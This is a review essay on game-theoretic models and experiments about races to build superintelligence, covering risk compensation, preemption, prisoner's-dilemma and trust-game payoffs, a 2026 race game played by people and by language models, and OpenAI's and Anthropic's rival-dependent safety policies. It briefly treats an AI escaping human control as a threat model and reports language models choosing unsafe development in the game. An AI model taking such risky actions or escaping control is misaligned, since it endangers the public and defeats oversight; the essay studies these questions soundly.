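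Their example of growing decisiveness, the atomic bomb, is more relevant to the question. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and American spending rose sharply. The United States went ahead with the Trinity test in 1945 even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But calculations by the project's scientists had made this look very improbable, so the test is weak evidence that they neglected safety to win.

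If AI follows the same course, the race will become more dangerous as the route to superintelligence becomes clearer. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that unfounded talk of rapid, certain progress can increase the risk, because states act on how decisive they believe the race to be.

### Safer technology and bolder deployment

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that better safety research can backfire, even though it makes precautions easier for a team to take. In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without risk.

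In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is a step ahead, and using the weaker version carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster. What the states do depends on the risk of using the most powerful version:

- Above about 20 per cent, both wait. If the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version.
- Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard still waits, but if it catches up, both use the most powerful version.
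- Below about 17 per cent, both use the most powerful version straight away.

A safety improvement that cut this risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Each use would be safer, but states that had held back would no longer do so. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. They assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available, so the result doesn't depend on the states failing to coordinate.

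Once the risk is below 17 per cent, further improvement does reduce the danger, because the states are already using the most powerful version and can't become bolder. With higher enmity, states reach this point at a higher level of risk. Safety research is therefore less likely to backfire in a bitter race than in a mild one, although the bitter race is at least as dangerous to begin with. In a race to build a singleton, the larger worry may be that enmity makes states deploy dangerous systems before safety improves.

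In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, a bigger lead always lets the leader be at least as careful as a smaller one would. But in Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard that catches up may become more careful, because it can then compete with a version of the technology it understands. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance, the race can be more dangerous when one side is behind than when the two are level. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also linked a player's position in the race to its willingness to take risks.

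The models differ because in Armstrong and colleagues' model the leader can always choose a safety level that makes undercutting pointless, while in Stafford and colleagues' model the laggard might still win by gambling. The leader may then deploy early too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. A lead gives the leader time for safety only if the laggard is too far behind for a gamble to be worthwhile, or doesn't much mind losing.

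### How much depends on the other assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. This fits a singleton, which could stop everyone else as soon as it succeeded. But losing teams may run dangerous tests before the race ends, and may carry on afterwards if the winner can't stop them. Emery-Xu and colleagues also count the loser's precautions. If these count as much as the winner's, the chance of disaster in the first two-team example, with e = 1 and no information, rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Each team takes less care because it now bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness when it wins.

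In the model, the teams also agree about how bad a disaster would be. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ on this, a state that feared disaster more took fewer precautions when racing a careless rival than when racing one like itself. Adding a careful party to the race therefore doesn't guarantee careful development.

Each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model sets its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing can. In the pacing model, faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance. Transparency also helps, because firms can see when a rival breaks away and respond. This is compatible with the information hazard in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams learn how strong their rivals are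 but can't make their own restraint depend on a rival's. An inspection system that verified restraint without revealing exactly how close the race was might provide the benefit of transparency without the information hazard.

The score c − s also means that every precaution lowers a team's chance of winning. In commercial races, developers still have reasons to be cautious. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race of many rounds in which other people may find out that a developer has skipped its precautions and refuse to use its products. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. Both reasons for caution are weaker in a race for a singleton. A developer that expects to face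 no competition once it wins has less to fear from losing customers, and one that waits to learn from a rival's success may never be able to use what it learns.

Finally, any failure in the model is a disaster for everyone and ends the race, whereas some real accidents mainly hurt whoever caused them. For example, more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil as the US military rapidly modernised its aircraft during the Second World War, but the military kept flying. Stafford and colleagues also tested a version in which a disaster harms only the state responsible. Safety improvements could still backfire, and a capable rival that was behind could still be more dangerous than an equal one. States no longer had reason to deploy early to prevent a rival's accident, but wanting to win was enough to make them take risks.

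## What people, AI models and companies do when they fall behind

The models discussed so far assume that contenders calculate their interests correctly. Two studies published in 2026 tested how people and language models actually behave in a simple AI race. OpenAI and Anthropic have also written down how they may respond if a rival takes fewer precautions.

### People in a race game

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online, each playing a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more straight away. If both players chose safe development, each earned 1 unit for the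 round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. After each round, both could see each other's choices and progress.

The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so nobody knew when the race would end. Whoever had taken more steps won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split it. Only the winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk rose in proportion to the player's share of unsafe choices, from zero for a player who made none to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. One player's setback did not harm the other.

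Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the average under these rules, and the maximum risk is 90 per cent. If both players are always safe, they tie and earn 59 units each. A player who is unsafe once, against a rival who never is, runs a 10 per cent risk of losing everything but otherwise wins the whole prize, and earns 99 on average. If both are unsafe in every round, each earns about 7 on average. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, two players who are always unsafe earn about 27 each. With a maximum of 10 per cent they earn 61, slightly more than two safe players, so people in that group had little reason to play safe.

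From the second round on, people made the unsafe choice 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent (98 participants), and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 per cent (105 participants) or 90 per cent (138 participants). Domingos and Han had expected people to be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no difference. They added the 10 per cent group after seeing how people played. Participants also chose between gambles before the race, and those who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to make the unsafe choice in the race.

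The rival's last choice was the best predictor of what a player did next. The odds of a player making an unsafe choice were more than twice as high when the rival's last choice had been unsafe as when it had been safe.

Falling behind mattered less than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just made safe choices, each step a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or reversed. On average across all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to make unsafe choices.

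One reason may be that unsafe players move faster, so they are more often in front. Their speed would also help explain why winners made unsafe choices 16 percentage points more often than losers. The experiment can't easily separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that put the player there. Domingos and Han also examined position and the rival's last choice only after their planned comparisons had found nothing, so both results need repeating.

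### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports on seven language models that played the game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human average of 56 per cent. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

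The models also differed in how they responded to risk. GPT-5-nano was mostly safe even when the maximum risk was 10 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash was always unsafe at that level and still unsafe 54 per cent of the time at 90 per cent. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every round at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which roughly matches the best strategy calculated above.

Two groups can have similar averages and still behave very differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among people, but only two among races by Claude Opus 5. A group of people includes some who are cautious and some who are reckless, while copies of one model tend to behave alike. The safety of a race between such copies may therefore depend heavily on which model is playing.

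How players react to each other also varies. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next choice from the state of the race. The rival's last choice was the most useful predictor for people and Claude Sonnet 5, while the distance between the players was the most useful for GPT-5-nano. No single predictor stood out for GPT-5.4-nano.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two OpenAI models. With no description of the player's character, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading, 30 per cent in the middle and 33 per cent when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano's rate hardly changed with position, at 84, 85 and 87 per cent. Adding players had no consistent effect on either model. GPT-5-nano's unsafe rate rose from 16 per cent with three players to 27 per cent with four, then fell to 22 per cent with five.

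Instructions affected the models' choices far more than position did. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Under the more risk-seeking descriptions, GPT-5-nano was unsafe more often when leading than when last, probably because the copies in front had already made unsafe choices.

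It is not clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round had changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Larger models may do better, but a sensible-looking choice doesn't prove that a model understood the race.

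### How to test the effect of a larger prize

Both studies kept the prize at 100 units, so they can show how players respond to being behind or to an unsafe rival, but not whether a larger prize makes players less careful. The objection to racing for a singleton depends on whether it does. The closest evidence comes from older tournament experiments that Domingos and Han cite, in which people often took more risks when the contest was closer to winner-take-all.

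A better test would keep the total prize at 100 and change how the players divide it. Multiplying the prize would be a poor test, because a winner would also have more to lose from a setback. In one group, the winner would take everything, as now, and in another, the winner would get 60 and the loser 40. In the nine-round example with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a single unsafe choice against a safe rival would raise a player's average earnings from 59 to 63 under the 60-40 split, compared with 99 under winner-take-all. If people chose much more safely under the 60-40 split, this would support the claim that a winner-take-all prize weakens precautions. If they behaved as before, the result would count against the claim, at least for small sums of money.

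A third group could play for a larger total, split between winner and loser in the same proportions as in one of the other groups. This would test a prediction of Gan's model that labs behave the same way when everything at stake grows by the same factor.

Two other changes would bring the game closer to a race for superintelligence. A setback would wipe out both players' earnings, because a catastrophe in a real race would harm the loser too. The experimenters would also give a randomly chosen player a head start, so that who was behind no longer depended on how careful each player had been.

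### Safety policies that depend on rivals

People in the race game often responded to an unsafe choice by making one themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the company a limited right to do something similar. The policy covers risks of severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the capability level it calls High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the more dangerous Critical level, OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development.

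The exception lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another leading developer has built or released a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the rival has already made the world more dangerous, which limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause soon drew criticism.

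In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams become reckless by undercutting each other's precautions. OpenAI's clause forbids undercutting. The company may reduce its precautions in response to a careless rival, but never below the rival's level. If every developer followed the same rule, none could be the first to reduce its precautions. But a single developer that ignored the rule could lead the others to reduce theirs to just above its own level.

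OpenAI's reasoning also fits misuse better than loss of control. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, a safeguard on OpenAI's model will prevent fewer attacks. But if a rival has built an AI that might escape human control, a second such AI adds to the danger because it might escape too. OpenAI would therefore find it much harder to show that weaker safeguards against loss of control leave the overall risk unchanged.

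Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says the old policy required certain safety measures at each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not meet them. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. An Anthropic executive had told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

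Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

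The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons. But its promises to delay its most capable models depend on its rivals. The most capable models are those that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that appear to have at least doubled the pace of AI progress.

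| Situation | What Anthropic promises for its most capable models |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no rival is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all close rivals have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay until it can |
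| A rival has a better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close rival has weak safety measures | No specific promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

Anthropic has promised to delay if it is well ahead or if its rivals are careful, which are the situations where it would lose least by delaying. It has made no such promise for a close race against a careless rival, the kind of race that appears most dangerous in the models in the previous section. The promises also require good evidence about what rivals are doing, so a rival could make them much weaker by keeping its progress secret.

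Anthropic has set some limits on using its rivals as an excuse. If it believes AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, it may still go ahead partly because other companies' systems would pose much of that risk anyway. It must then report how its models and precautions compare with those of its rivals, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

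In Gan's model, a rule that slows every lab reduces the danger much more than one lab's restraint. This gives some support to the claim that one company achieves little by stopping alone, although the claim is also convenient for a company that wants to continue. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no AI company can slow down by itself without help from regulators.

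These policies are good evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, but much weaker evidence about singletons, because their clauses apply whether a rival wants customers or world dominance.

### Shorter tests and a pause in training

When OpenAI introduced its clause on rivals in April 2025, The Decoder pointed to reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. One would expect a race to reduce testing time, but OpenAI said it was relying more on automated tests because it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and its tests had to keep up.

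Every model covered by OpenAI's 2025 framework goes through automated tests. The company's safety advisers can then ask for slower investigations, such as attempts by experts to misuse the model or studies in a biology laboratory. Automation may let a company find the same problems in less time, so a shorter review isn't necessarily less careful. But some dangers take people time to discover, and a company that fits its tests to its release schedule may miss them. A fair comparison should measure how many serious problems each kind of review catches and how long it takes.

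In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its model development, citing two warning signs in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. One was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the other was early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It also introduced new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

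Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating, so it needed stronger safeguards.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. By August 2026, Astra was already close to the threshold or past it, and OpenAI was rewriting the framework and still working out what the rule on halting required.

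Even so, the pause counts against the idea that companies in a race always cut precautions. OpenAI gave up some speed and computing power while it had strong competitors, after a security incident and its own tests pointed to a specific danger. A developer racing to build a singleton might get no such warning before it builds a system that causes a catastrophe.

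## When fear of catastrophe stops a race and when it does not

OpenAI paused because of a specific danger to its own work. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a much larger danger, a catastrophe that spares nobody, would not stop a race, because a state that holds back suffers the same catastrophe when its rival goes ahead. Roussel and colleagues, however, argue that countries will stop out of pure self-interest if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with defeat.

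### Why the size of a shared disaster can drop out

David Tan, a finance researcher, models two states that can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). Deploying it costs I. With probability π it works and is worth V, and with probability 1 − π it causes a disaster that costs each state D. The leader, which deploys first, keeps a share 1 − S of the value, and the follower gets S, which Tan takes to be close to zero. Their expected payoffs are

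$$L=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I,\qquad F=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D.$$

Suppose that I is 1, D is 10, π is 0.6, S is 0 and V is 5. On average, the leader gains 3 from the prize and loses 4 to disaster. It also loses 1 by deploying, so its expected payoff is −2. The follower faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize, so its expected payoff is −4. Both payoffs are negative, but leading is better by 2. If D were 100, the leader's expected payoff would be −38 and the follower's −40, and leading would still be better by 2. The expected loss from disaster is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a state compares them.

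Tan derives two thresholds from these payoffs. A state would rather lead than follow once V is above the preemption threshold,

$$V_P=\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi},$$

which is 1.67 in the example. But deploying is worthwhile in itself only above the survival threshold,

$$V_S=\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi},$$

which is 8.33. Tan calls the range between them the suicide region, because states there deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse disaster raises the survival threshold and leaves the preemption threshold where it was. At D = 100 the region stretches from 1.67 to 68.3.

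Neither state ends up benefiting from going first. Each would like to deploy just before the other at V = 5 and at every lower value down to 1.67. If V rises gradually from a low level, one of them therefore deploys at 1.67, and both then expect −4 instead of the zero they would have had if neither had deployed. A planner who counted the losses of both states would wait until V reached 15.

Sharing the prize can close the gap between the thresholds. If S is below one half, the gap exists only when

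$$D>\frac{SI}{(1-2S)(1-\pi)}.$$

With S = 0 any disaster at all is enough, while with S = 0.25 the example needs a D above 1.25. (The paper prints a different condition, which contains V and does not follow from its own two thresholds.)

In Tan's model, the chance of a disaster matters even though its size does not. If π fell from 0.6 to 0.15, the leader would be much less likely to get anything, so the preemption threshold would rise from 1.67 to 6.67. This weakens one of his conclusions. He expects a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that people survive, to do little to slow the race, since it would only make states think a catastrophe would be worse. But an accident might also convince them that their AI is less likely to work, and by his formula they would then wait longer.

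A cost that falls on the leader alone doesn't cancel either. If a state had to post a bond of 20, twice D, and lost it when its AI failed, the preemption threshold would rise to 15, the level the planner would choose. Tan admits that nobody could post a bond worth twice the cost of global ruin, though a smaller one would still help.

### What the rival does if you wait

Tan contrasts his result with nuclear deterrence, where fear of disaster does restrain both sides. In his version of a nuclear stand-off, π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, and D is the cost of retaliation if it doesn't. A state that holds its fire gets zero, because the peace continues. The threshold for striking is then

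$$\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{\pi},$$

which rises with D. With the numbers above it comes to 8.33, exactly the survival threshold for AGI. The attacker's payoff has the same form in both cases. All that differs is what happens to a state that waits. In the nuclear case its rival waits too, and in the AGI case its rival deploys. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, which sets out Tan's argument for general readers, accordingly treats defeat as guaranteed for the side that holds back.

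The cancellation therefore depends on an assumption about the rival. Suppose that a state thinks its rival will deploy with probability r if it waits, and that otherwise nobody deploys. With S = 0, it should deploy only if V is above

$$\frac{I+(1-r)(1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

When r is 1, this is Tan's preemption threshold, and when r is 0, it is the survival threshold. At V = 5 and D = 10, waiting is better if the rival is less than 50 per cent likely to deploy. At D = 100, waiting is better if the rival is less than 95 per cent likely to deploy. So the size of the disaster matters again once the state has some doubt that its rival will deploy, and the worse the disaster, the less doubt is needed to make waiting better.

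The rival must also deploy at the same moment and with the same risk. Tan assumes that safety improves with time spent on research, so a rival that deploys later may deploy something safer. If π has risen to 0.7 by then, the follower's expected payoff is −3 when D is 10 and −30 when D is 100, compared with −2 and −38 for leading straight away. The state should therefore go first when D is 10 and wait when D is 100.

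Tan's assumption can still be defended. If both states expect V to pass 8.33 one day, each knows that the other will want to deploy then even without a rival. Each therefore has reason to deploy slightly earlier, which gives the other reason to go earlier still, all the way down to 1.67. At each step the choice is between deploying now and letting the rival deploy a moment later, when the risk is practically the same. But this reasoning works only if there is a point at which someone would deploy unprompted. If the disaster is so bad that V will never reach the survival threshold, neither state has reason to expect the other to start. The reasoning also assumes that the states can time their moves very finely and don't talk to each other.

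According to Tan, a leader would go back to the survival threshold if reliable monitoring showed that the rival would be unable to deploy for a long time, because the leader would then have time to be careful. He warns that monitoring could have the opposite effect near the end of the race, when a state that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. He thinks a promise to share the prize would reduce that temptation.

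### The same cancellation in a model where restraint is possible

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the rival's choice of whether to race instead of assuming that it will. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance, x, is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c.

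Take A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 10. These are the payoffs to one country:

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | 60 | 34 |
| Accelerate | 66 | 50 |

Accelerating is better whatever the rival does, yet both countries would prefer 60 each to 50 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by breaking a bargain that would have been good for both. If c is 30 instead, the payoffs change:

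| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | 60 | 14 |
| Accelerate | 46 | 30 |

Now a country does best by copying its rival. Mutual restraint is stable, and so is a mutual race, although both countries prefer restraint. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and several writers on AI call it a trust game because the difficulty is being sure of the other side. The game becomes a trust game when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 16 here. If the loser got 60 instead of 20, the threshold would fall to 8, so a smaller danger would be enough.

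In the right-hand column of both tables, accelerating is better by 16. Once the rival accelerates, both countries incur c whether or not the first also accelerates, so c cancels, as in Tan's model. Accelerating is therefore the better choice in both models against a rival that is certain to race, but the models differ on whether a country should be certain. As Tan notes when comparing his work with RAND's, he begins with the race already under way and the rival's acceleration as the default, whereas Abraham and colleagues begin when both countries can still choose. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) concede that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and add that a country's own behaviour affects what its opponent does.

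RAND's researchers also model a game of many rounds, in which AGI has some chance of arriving each round and countries gain from ordinary progress until it does. Suppose that chance is 10 per cent, and a country that accelerates alone gains 2 more per round than it would under mutual restraint. If each country has to keep to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable only when c is above 34 instead of 16. If a country instead gained 2 more per round under mutual restraint than by accelerating alone, restraint would be stable however small the disaster. Gains before AGI arrives can therefore matter more than the final danger, especially while AGI seems far off.

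Countries that can change pace may also restrain each other by threatening to accelerate permanently, though this depends on detecting cheating, as it does for Fudenberg and Koh's firms. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise concludes that risks that accumulate as AI advances could create conditions for cooperation.

### When a catastrophe costs more than defeat

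In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of racing teams, a disaster is never worse than the worst possible defeat. Roussel and colleagues drop this limit. In their model, two states choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses is completely safe, while one that races has a safety level, s, of 0.85, so its victory carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The winner's advantage, W, plays the role that enmity plays in the earlier model. A safe win is worth 1, and one by the rival is worth 1 − W. The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is on the same scale, so when W is 1, defeat is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C.

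Luck works as it does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, but with 1/σ in place of m, so luck matters more when σ is higher. A state that races while the other pauses gains the equivalent of an extra 0.15 of capability. If the two states are equally capable and σ = 0.1, this raises the racing state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

Suppose two states are equal and the winner's advantage is 1. If C is 1, a state that races against a pausing rival expects 0.57, compared with 0.50 if both pause. Racing is also better against a racing rival, so the states face a prisoner's dilemma. If C is 5, a state that races alone expects 0.08, which is less than the 0.50 it expects if both pause, so neither wants to break a mutual pause. But a state that pauses while its rival races expects −0.43, compared with −0.33 if both race, so the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to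 pause. If C is 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does.

For equal states, the formulas in the paper's appendix give a lower threshold, below which racing is the only stable outcome, and an upper one, above which pausing is:

$$\frac{W(1-e^{-B})}{2(1-s)}-1\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{sW(e^{B}-1)}{2(1-s)}-1,\qquad B=\frac{1-s}{\sigma}.$$

| Equal rivals, s = 0.85 | Only racing is stable if C is below | Only pausing is stable if C is above |
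|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.05 | 2.17 | 53 |

Restraint is harder to sustain when the winner takes everything. If the harm from a catastrophe is 1.2, two states that trust each other can both pause when the loser gets 30 per cent of what the winner gets (W = 0.7), but they both race when the loser gets nothing. If the harm is 7, the states pause even without trust when the loser gets 30 per cent, but they still need trust to pause when the loser gets nothing.

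Reducing the role of luck has a similar effect. Halving σ from 0.1 to 0.05 hardly changes the lower threshold but raises the upper one from 8.86 to 53. When luck matters this little, even states that fear catastrophe far more than defeat will race if they expect their rival to.

As the danger grows, a state can justify pausing with less trust in its rival. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state should pause at C = 2 only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that its rival will pause. Being 20 per cent sure is enough at C = 5.

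Above the upper threshold, a state should pause even if its rival is certain to race, which Tan's cancellation seems to rule out. The models differ on what a state gives up by holding back. In Tan's model, the follower has lost for good and faces the same danger as if it had led. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses against a racing equal still wins 18 per cent of the time, and its win is completely safe. Pausing therefore lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent. If C is large enough, that small reduction outweighs the better chance of victory from racing. As luck matters less, the pausing state's chance of winning falls towards zero and the upper threshold rises without limit, which leads back to Tan's result.

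### The effect of a lead

When one state is ahead, Roussel and colleagues describe a fourth possible outcome besides a race, a pause and a trust game. They call it subversion, and in it the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. At a gap of 0.2, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the laggard has a 12 per cent chance of overtaking the frontrunner if both pause and a 38 per cent chance if it races alone. It will race alone if C is below about 3.6, and the frontrunner prefers to pause whatever the laggard does if C is above about 1.4.

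Above 3.6, the frontrunner and the laggard both pause without needing to trust each other. Equal rivals pause only above 8.86. In this model, a clear lead can therefore make restraint easier, provided the laggard also fears the catastrophe. If it doesn't, the frontrunner's caution gives the laggard a chance to catch up.

### How far to trust the figures

Several of the model's assumptions favour restraint. The most important is that after a pause, one of the two states still builds superintelligence, with no risk at all. In the real world, precautions might take decades or never be good enough, and a government that paused would then be giving up an even chance of a safe victory for a long wait. The model also assumes that the choice is made only once and that the race ends when somebody wins.

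The 15 per cent risk is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of disasters on this scale at 10 per cent or more. The surveys do not establish a risk of exactly 15 per cent. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk and gave a correspondingly smaller advantage, the thresholds for equal rivals would be 2.9 and 5.2.

They also think that states increasingly see loss of control as damaging. They cite the open letters of 2023, opinion polls in which most Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, the Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence of concern, but it doesn't measure how much worse than defeat a government thinks a catastrophe would be, and the model's result depends on that comparison.

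### Whether rulers would rather win

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race for superintelligence is inherently a trust game. They start from two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about their own survival. But an AI able to overpower a great military would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control. Even under control, it could give a handful of officials or executives enough power to overthrow their own government. A rival might also start a war to stop the project. Given these risks, they conclude, each side should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

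In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. A state should then hold back if it is more than about 11 per cent sure that its rival will. They conclude that inspections need not be perfect, since even modest confidence would be enough. But the threshold is low because the illustration values mutual restraint so far above every other outcome.

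Another of their examples shows how a state that cares only about survival might still build superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome equally bad. It therefore builds. It would hold back if it could reduce the chance of China going ahead to below 10 per cent, which would be the purpose of a treaty with inspections.

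In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction, people who favour racing value racing alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3, a mutual race at 2 and restraint alone at 0. Unlike in Katzke and Futerman's ranking, racing alone beats mutual restraint. That difference is enough to make the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to hold back is worth little unless cheats can be punished.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how dangerous superintelligence must be for a state to prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. If the present situation is valued at zero and losing control is k times as bad as winning is good, the state prefers restraint once the chance of losing control exceeds 1/(1 + k). This threshold is 10 per cent for k = 9 and 1 per cent for k = 99. The post was partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that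 deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. By this formula, he would be right only if losing control were no worse than winning is good.

The formula doesn't include how bad it is to lose to a rival, because mutual restraint in the forum post's model leaves both sides as they are. In Roussel and colleagues' model, somebody still wins after a mutual pause, so a worse defeat makes racing more attractive from the start. But even in the forum post's model, fear of defeat affects how much trust is needed. Suppose k is 9 and the chance of losing control is 20 per cent. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, a state should hold back when it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will too. If defeat is five times as bad, it needs to be at least 71 per cent sure.

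Nobody has measured k for the people who would decide. The post cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who have both put the risk of disaster at 10 per cent or more and kept building. They may expect others to build anyway, or they may value winning more highly than the post assumes. One commenter pointed out that a leader might hope to escape ageing and death by getting superintelligence quickly, which mutual restraint would delay. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he would not be satisfied with a draw, but a slogan is poor evidence of what a president would do if his advisers told him that the risk was one in five.

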